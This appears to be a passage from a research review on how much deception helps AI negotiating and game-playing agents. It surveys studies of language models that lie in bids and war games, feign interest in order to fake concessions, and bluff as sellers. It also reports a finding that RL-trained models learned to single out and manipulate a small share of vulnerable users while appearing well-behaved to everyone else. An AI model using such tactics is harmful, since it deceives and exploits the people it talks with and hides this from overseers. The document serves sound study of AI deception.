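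The honesty ratings are more informative. Students rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that the opponent always asked for what it needed. The dishonest policy averaged 7.6 and the goal-oriented one 8.6. Students noticed some difference but still thought the dishonest policy was fairly honest. False requests may be easier to miss in ordinary trade proposals than in explicit announcements, although Efstathiou points out that the dishonest policy told no lies in some games.

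In his list of contributions, he nevertheless states that manipulation "was effective against the humans" in both studies and that the agents won more games than people did. The second claim is true of Catan, but the agents and people tied in the Taikun study. He is more cautious in his chapter on the Catan study, where he estimates that showing an effect would take hundreds of participants, if not thousands.

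### Persuasion in the full game

*Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents* (Keizer, Guhe and colleagues, 2017), to which Efstathiou and Lemon also contributed, analysed 62 full games of Catan. In each game, one experienced player faced three copies of the same bot and negotiated in a chat window.

Some bots could add an argument to an offer, for example that the trade would give the other player the wheat needed to build a settlement immediately. This is persuasion by pointing out a benefit, which needn't involve a lie. Two bots had the same building strategy and basic negotiating rules, but only one could add arguments. People won 5 of 17 games against the bot without arguments and 4 of 15 against the bot with them. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take more than 4,000 games with each bot, and Keizer and colleagues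 acknowledge that they had too few games for strong claims.

They found a much larger difference when they improved the building strategy and kept the arguments. People won 7 of 10 games against the persuasive bot with the older strategy, but 4 of 15 against the one with the newer strategy. An effect of talk is hard to find in a game like this because so many other things affect who wins.

### Belief in simpler games

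Economists can measure belief more directly in games based on Crawford and Sobel's model, where the listener's only decision is how to respond to a message. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), a sender saw a number drawn at random from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver chose a higher one.

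When the sender wanted a choice 4 higher than the truth, babbling was the only equilibrium, so in theory receivers should always have chosen 5. But the messages carried some information, and receivers relied on them more than the theory predicts. Some receivers always believed the sender. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds.

Relying on the messages was partly reasonable, because some senders always told the truth. When the message was "5", the true number averaged 3.25. A receiver who believed the message would choose 5, and so would one who ignored it, since 5 is the average of the possible numbers. Under Cai and Wang's payoff rule, each would earn about 70 points on average, while a receiver who discounted the message and chose 3 would earn about 80. So the best response to people can be to believe them a little, which neither of Taikun's opponents can do.

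In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) ran a similar game with 118 students in Taiwan, using the numbers 1 to 5. When the players' interests matched, receivers followed the message in all but 4 of 245 cases. When the sender had a strong reason to exaggerate, receivers who saw "5" chose 3.4 on average. A receiver who fully believed the message would choose 5, and one who ignored it would choose 3, so the average choice was about a fifth of the way from ignoring the message to fully believing it.

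That average could come from everyone believing a little or from a minority believing completely. If every receiver believed either completely or not at all, one in five would be a believer. If one in five Taikun players were gullible, an experimenter would need about 10,000 games with each learner to detect the gain from talk.

Hsieh and Wang also tried a simpler version with three numbers, and behaviour came closer to the theory's predictions. This might mean people are harder to mislead when a game is easy to understand. But the same students had already played 20 rounds of the harder version, so practice may also explain the difference.

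In most of these experiments, senders can only choose from a list of numbers, which is an unusual way to talk. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) compared numbers with free text. Among 74 participants, mostly undergraduates, some senders picked a number with a slider while others typed whatever they liked. Receivers' choices followed the truth more closely with text (a correlation of 0.64) than with numbers (0.47), although Minozzi and Woon had expected free text to bring people closer to the theory.

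Senders gained more than receivers from free text. When the players' interests were furthest apart, text raised senders' average payoff by about $1.16 and receivers' by about $0.14, which was too little to distinguish from no change. Ordinary language seems to give a speaker more influence over a listener, though listeners in this experiment weren't worse off for it.

These results probably overstate how much people would believe a rival in Taikun. Unlike rivals in Taikun, the players in these experiments share some interest in communicating, because both do badly if the receiver's choice is far too low, even when the sender wants to exaggerate. The experiments also didn't test withholding, because the receivers had nothing to withhold.

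### Practising on a simulated person

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built a more realistic practice partner than the gullible opponent, one that imitates recorded human behaviour. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree.

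The researchers first trained a language model to imitate these conversations. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, which trained it to score more points against a fixed copy of the imitator, and with planning, which let it simulate how the conversation might continue before choosing a reply. They tested each version against the imitator and against people, who thought they were talking to another person.

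| Negotiator | Score against the imitator | Deals with the imitator | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

With both improvements, the model scored 2.9 points more against the imitator but 0.1 points less against people. When people agreed to a deal, it averaged 8.0 points instead of 6.2, but more than four in ten conversations ended without a deal. Overall, it outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2.

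Lewis and colleagues found that the improved models tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked better on the imitator than on people, who often walked away with nothing rather than give in. The imitator had learned from human conversations, but it didn't reproduce how people react to a partner who refuses to compromise.

The models also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could later "concede" them. In one published conversation with a human partner, the model asked for books that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up and got every item that did have value for it. Lewis and colleagues found many cases of this tactic but don't report how often it worked on people.

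The learner in Taikun may have had the same problem with repetition, since it practised against an opponent that reacts the same way to every announcement. Four of the ten students in the Taikun study described the learner as persistent in its requests, and six said it mostly refused to trade. A person can stop trading with a rival they find stubborn, but the gullible opponent has no rule for doing so.

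## Running the comparison with language models

Efstathiou and Lemon could stop the Taikun learner from making announcements by removing three moves from its list. A language model writes its own messages, so there is no list to shorten. It can mislead by inventing a fact or by saying something true at the right moment. Experimenters who want an honest speaker have to instruct the model, train it or filter what it writes, and each of these methods can also change how well it plays.

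A language model is also harder to control as a listener. Efstathiou set Taikun's gullible opponent to shift by 5 percentage points per announcement. A language model's gullibility has to be measured, because it depends on the model's training, its prompt and the conversation so far.

A full comparison has four conditions, in which a speaker that is allowed to mislead and one that is not each play against a gullible listener and a wary one. The aim is to measure how much more the option to mislead helps the speaker against the gullible listener than against the wary one.

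### Honest speakers

Leaving deception out of the prompt doesn't make a speaker honest. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six language models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. The client, another model (GPT-4o), saw only what the bidders wrote. One prompt allowed deception and the other didn't mention it. The models made at least one false claim in 90% to 98% of single-round sessions when deception was allowed, and in 84% to 94% when it wasn't mentioned. Permission hardly changed the win rates. The largest rise was from 8% to 12%, or two extra wins in 50 scenarios.

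Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, met the same problem in a war game between 20 copies of GPT-5 mini. Each player could announce whom it would attack next. Players made false announcements even without permission to lie, and made them more often with it. Both experiments therefore compare players that lie with players that lie somewhat more. The false announcements were at least easy to detect, by comparing each player's announced move with its actual one. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses the same check and also counts how many of the lies profit the liar.

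Ying and colleagues also let the models learn. After a session, a model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, with guidance towards honesty, deception or neither. When deception was allowed, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after this review, and it also lied more. The model could also have learned to write better bids in other ways, so the rise doesn't measure what lying is worth. It is better to compare this model with an honesty-guided one, because both learn by the same method. Ying and colleagues report that honest strategies often failed on unfamiliar tasks while deceptive ones carried over, which suggests that guidance towards honesty can also change how widely a skill applies.

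Stronger methods do produce honest speakers. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game in which four agents discuss four rooms and then each choose one. Three rooms hold food, worth 2 points to an agent alone or 1 point each to two agents who share. The fourth, the "death room", costs a point, and only one agent knows which room it is. In one set of experiments, the informed agent was Qwen3.6-27B and the other three were copies of Gemma 4 31B, both open-weight models. The researchers ran 49 games with each version of Qwen.

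| Version of the informed agent | Games with deception | Alone in a food room |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86% | 80% |
| Strongest steering towards honesty | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 37% |

Steering adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. Part of the 53-point fall under steering follows from the game's rules, so the gain from deception may be smaller than the fall suggests. If nobody enters the death room, four agents must share three rooms. At most two of them can then be alone, so an average player would be alone at most half the time. An honest warning that everyone believes therefore lowers the speaker's chances considerably, however well the speaker plays.

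The steered agent did worse than this average. Casey and colleagues point out that Qwen responded more slowly than the Gemma agents, which could hear the warning and claim the good rooms first. They found no failed moves or garbled messages, but they can't rule out some loss of ability.

The two honest versions also differ from each other. Listeners voiced doubt about the steered model's longer warnings 4% of the time, compared with 37% for the trained model's short ones. At least one listener entered the death room in 22% of the trained model's games and in none of the steered model's. The two methods made Qwen about equally honest but not equally persuasive, so the measured gain from deception would depend on which one an experimenter used.

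### Gullible and wary listeners

The most direct way to set a listener's credulity is in its prompt. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which a customer-service agent deals with a customer who is owed something, such as a refund. The researchers first confirm that the agent knows what the customer is owed. The agent then receives an honest prompt, a prompt with a business incentive to refuse, or an explicit instruction to lie. The customer is another language model that starts with low, medium or high trust, which affects how readily it checks the agent's claims. The researchers tested eighteen models in 18,144 interactions.

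The figures below are averages over the 11 models that lied often enough to compare. A lie generally succeeds if the customer doesn't catch it and the agent then withholds what it owes.

| Agent's prompt | Customer's trust | Lies caught | Lies that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Low | 72% | 18% |
| Incentive | High | 32% | 58% |
| Instruction to lie | Low | 95% | 5% |
| Instruction to lie | High | 57% | 43% |

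These results mostly confirm that the trust setting worked, since the researchers designed the trusting customer to check less. They don't measure the gain from lying, because the success rate covers only interactions that contain a lie. It has no counterpart under the honest prompt, where an agent might also refuse a refund without saying anything false. The instruction to lie also came with a deceptive role and worked examples, which may be why customers caught more of the lies told under that instruction.

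Experimenters can instead choose a model that is naturally trusting or suspicious. In Casey and colleagues' main experiment, eight leading models took turns as the informed agent and as listeners over 392 games. Honest warnings reached 237 listeners, and about half of them voiced doubt. Claude Opus 5 voiced doubt 84% of the time, Claude Fable 5 76%, GPT-5.6 Sol 65% and GPT-5.6 Terra 60%. Current models are therefore far from uniformly gullible towards each other, at least in a competitive game where they don't know that anyone has special information.

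Listeners who voiced doubt entered the death room more often than those who didn't, 44% of the time compared with 21%. The lower rate is only slightly below the 25% expected from choosing at random, so a listener that raises no objection may still be ignoring what it hears. Experimenters therefore need to measure what listeners do as well as what they write.

Adding one sentence of context nearly eliminated this behaviour. When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without naming that agent, a listener entered the room in only 1 of 229 games with an honest informed agent, compared with 88% of such games in the original version. But the same change made six of the eight models much less deceptive as speakers, probably because the others pressed them to say what they knew. An experiment that alters the listener's prompt therefore has to hide the change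 from the speaker, or it alters the speaker's behaviour too.

A third approach gives the listener a record of the speaker's past honesty. Bhandary and colleagues tested four conditions, varying whether players were allowed to lie and whether they could see a summary of each neighbour's record. The table shows the share of players who survived in each condition.

| | No record | Record available |
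|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie | 26% | 32% |
| Permission to lie | 40% | 47% |

Permission raised survival by 14 percentage points without the record and 15 with it, so the record made almost no difference to its effect. The published percentages fit about 15 runs per cell, which is too few to distinguish a 14-point effect from a 15-point one. Every player received permission at the same time, so the figures don't measure what a liar gains at an honest rival's expense.

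Whichever method they use, experimenters need to check that it worked. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of agents moving around New York, defines gullibility as the share of misleading suggestions that a listener follows. It separately measures the share of helpful suggestions followed, because a listener that ignores every suggestion would otherwise look perfectly discerning. To use this measure, experimenters also need to record how often the listener makes the same move without any suggestion.

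Experimenters can also measure beliefs directly. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) uses logs of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies, to measure how far an accusation shifts a listener's opinion. It tests 40 model configurations on the same messages, so an experimenter could use such a test to choose listeners before running any games.

### Bluffing in the GLEE competition

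The closest test of honest and dishonest speakers under equal conditions comes from the GLEE competition of August 2026, where programs played economic games against a shared pool of people and other programs. In its persuasion game, a seller offers 20 products, one per round, and knows whether each is good. The buyer sees only the seller's message and the results of earlier rounds before deciding whether to buy.

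Let $p$ be the chance that a product is good, $v$ what a good one is worth to the buyer and $c$ the price. A bad product is worth nothing. If the seller recommends every good product and a share $r$ of the bad ones, a buyer that follows the recommendations at least breaks even when

$$p(v-c) \ge (1-p)\,r\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad r \le r^* = \frac{p(v-c)}{(1-p)c}$$

For example, if a third of products are good and a good one is worth twice its price, then $r^*$ is one-half. The seller can recommend up to half of the bad products before a rational buyer should ignore the recommendations.

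In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) randomly set the seller's bluff rate $r$ for each game to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They fixed the analysis in advance and assigned 7,391 games. The sellers followed rules and chose their wording independently of the bluff rate, so the honest sellers had the same skill as the others. This solves the problem of the honest speaker by giving up most of the free text.

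Where $r^*$ was at least 1, sellers that recommended everything sold 80.7% of products, compared with 61.3% for honest sellers. Those purchases aren't a sign of gullibility, because a buyer in those games would at least break even by buying every product blind. Where $r^*$ was below 1, a rational buyer that knew the seller recommended everything would buy nothing, yet these sellers' sales were only 6.7 percentage points lower than honest sellers' sales. Many buyers evidently kept buying from sellers whose recommendations carried no information, although the sellers still gained nothing by recommending everything.

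Buyers reacted over time. A seller that recommended everything made a sale in 78% of first rounds, but by the sixth round its rate had fallen to 46%, the same as an honest seller's. Part of the harm a bluff does to the seller therefore comes in later rounds, when buyers trust it less.

Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, describes this cost from a competitor's side. Some buyers tracked the seller's record and, after discovering one bluff, bought so little for the rest of the game that the seller lost more than the bluff had gained. Arnold responded by banning bluffs in the first three rounds and after three refusals in a row. However, a seller that never bluffed did no better overall when he replayed completed games with it. He gives no figures for either finding.

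The two findings are compatible if enough buyers don't keep track, since profits from them could cover the losses from those who do. The replays may also have skewed the results. If recorded buyers simply repeat their old decisions, the replays leave out the benefit of the trust an honest seller would have built. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, give a reason to be cautious about replays in general. In the competition's bargaining game, a change of policy lowered their agent's rating by 188 points in live play and by about twice as much in replays against opponents that couldn't react.

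They also ran a live version of their persuasion seller that stayed honest until the last three rounds, but they changed the buyer's rules at the same time, so they didn't estimate its effect. They describe the pool as one where sellers lie and buyers trust too little. This fits Galat and Rizoiu's results if buyers are poor at telling honest sellers from liars, and so trust honest sellers too little and liars too much.

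Wariness helped Arnold's own agent when it was the buyer. At first it occasionally gave distrusted sellers another chance, and in a sample of 102 games only 4.2% of the products it bought from them were good, compared with 76.3% of those it bought from trusted sellers. But wariness also has a drawback, since the agent's average score in the persuasion game against 11 programmed types of opponent rose from 0.269 to 0.312 when Arnold switched off its model of trust.

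The wording of a bluff may also matter. In Arnold's games, buyers accepted 74% of bluffs phrased in terms of loyalty and 60% of those phrased in terms of care. The program chose its phrasing based on what had worked before, so this doesn't show that the phrasing caused the sales. When Galat and Rizoiu assigned wording at random, persuasive language did slightly worse than a plain template, though the difference could be due to chance.

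### Training on users who are easy to mislead

In all these experiments, the speaker meets one listener or pool at a time and the experimenter compares averages. An average can hide manipulation of a few listeners. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

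The Taikun learner treated all its opponents alike, so it gained from deception only when a large enough share of them were gullible. A model that can tell which listeners are gullible can gain even when very few are. Its deception is also hard to detect. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of them.

Later work looked for the same pattern in models that had not trained on such users. In KnownLieBench, the 18 models under a business incentive lied in 24% to 25% of cases whether the customer was trusting or suspicious. This doesn't contradict Williams and Carroll, because the models could only infer trust from the conversation and could not learn who was easy to mislead. Fine-tuning models on the benchmark towards honesty reduced lying under an incentive, while fine-tuning them towards the company's interests didn't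 significantly increase it. Fine-tuning on grades for deception left the lying rate under an incentive about the same but made lies told under the honest prompt more successful, a change that an evaluation that only counted lies would have missed.

### A worked design

None of these studies reports win rates for honest and misleading speakers against both gullible and wary listeners.

| Study | Speakers | Listeners | Games | Missing |
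|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Deception allowed or unspecified | One client that can't check | 50 scenarios per setting | Honest speakers before learning, wary listeners |
| Bhandary and colleagues | With or without permission to lie | With or without a record | About 15 per cell | Honest speakers, individual wins |
| Casey and colleagues, Qwen games | Deceptive or made honest | Mostly trusting | 49 per version | Wary listeners |
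| KnownLieBench | Honest prompt, incentive or instruction to lie | Low, medium or high trust | 18,144 | A comparable result for honest speakers |
| Galat and Rizoiu | Five bluff rates, including zero | One mixed pool | 7,391 | Listeners separated by wariness |
| Arnold | Bluffing | Mixed pool and 11 programmed types | 400 per type in each game family | Figures for honest speakers |

A trading game like Taikun could be used for all four cells of the comparison. The players would write freely between trades but make the trades through a fixed menu, so that a program could score every game. Both players would get new secret goals in each game, which would stop the speaker from memorising one useful phrase.

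The speaker would start training as the same model in every cell and play the same number of games. A separate checker, with access to both players' goals and stocks, would read each message before it was sent. In the honest cells, it would return any message that was false or that would leave a neutral reader with a less accurate picture of the speaker's needs. In the other cells, it would return messages at random, at the same rate, so that speakers in both conditions spent the same time rewriting. All speakers could stay silent. Casey and colleagues counted silence as deception, which forces an honest speaker to help its rivals and combines the benefit of misleading them with the benefit of withholding information.

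To check that the speakers had equal skill, the experimenters would close the message channel after training and have both play the same set of opponents. If the speakers are equally skilled, about 4,800 games each would give an 80% chance of showing that their win rates differ by less than 3 points. A larger difference would mean that training had changed more than how the speakers talk.

The gullible and wary listeners would be the same model with fixed weights. Their prompts would differ only in one sentence, which the speaker would never see, about whether this rival's statements had usually proved true. Before training, the experimenters would put each listener in the same trading positions three times, with a true message, a false one and none. With no message, both listeners might refuse to give rock in 30% of positions. After "I need rock", true or not, the gullible one might refuse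 in 60%, while the wary one would stay near 30%. The experimenters would also ask a separate copy of each listener what it thought the rival needed, because refusals alone wouldn't show whether the listener believed the message.

The two listeners should trade equally well when nobody can talk. The experimenters would also repeat the check after training, using the speaker's own messages, in case the speaker had found wording that fooled the wary listener too.

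**Repeated training.** Efstathiou's 20,000 test games measure one trained policy precisely, but a second training run might produce a different policy. Suppose that win rates in one cell vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that each of $R$ runs per cell plays $G$ test games. When win rates are near 50%, the standard error of the final comparison is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + 0.25/G}{R}}$$

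If $\sigma$ is 4 percentage points and $G$ is 1,000, the experiment could detect these effects four times in five:

| Training runs per cell | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 6 | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| 12 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 24 | 1.8 points | 5 points |

Ten times as many test games would improve the second row only from 9.8 points to 9.2, so the money is better spent on more training runs. Detecting an effect as large as the one in Taikun would take about six runs per cell, or 24 in all, and slightly more when the experimenters have to estimate $\sigma$ from the runs.

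Further runs could train the unrestricted speaker against a crowd in which one listener in 50 is gullible. Testing should then use equal numbers of gullible and wary listeners, because 1,000 games against the training crowd would include only about 20 with a gullible listener.
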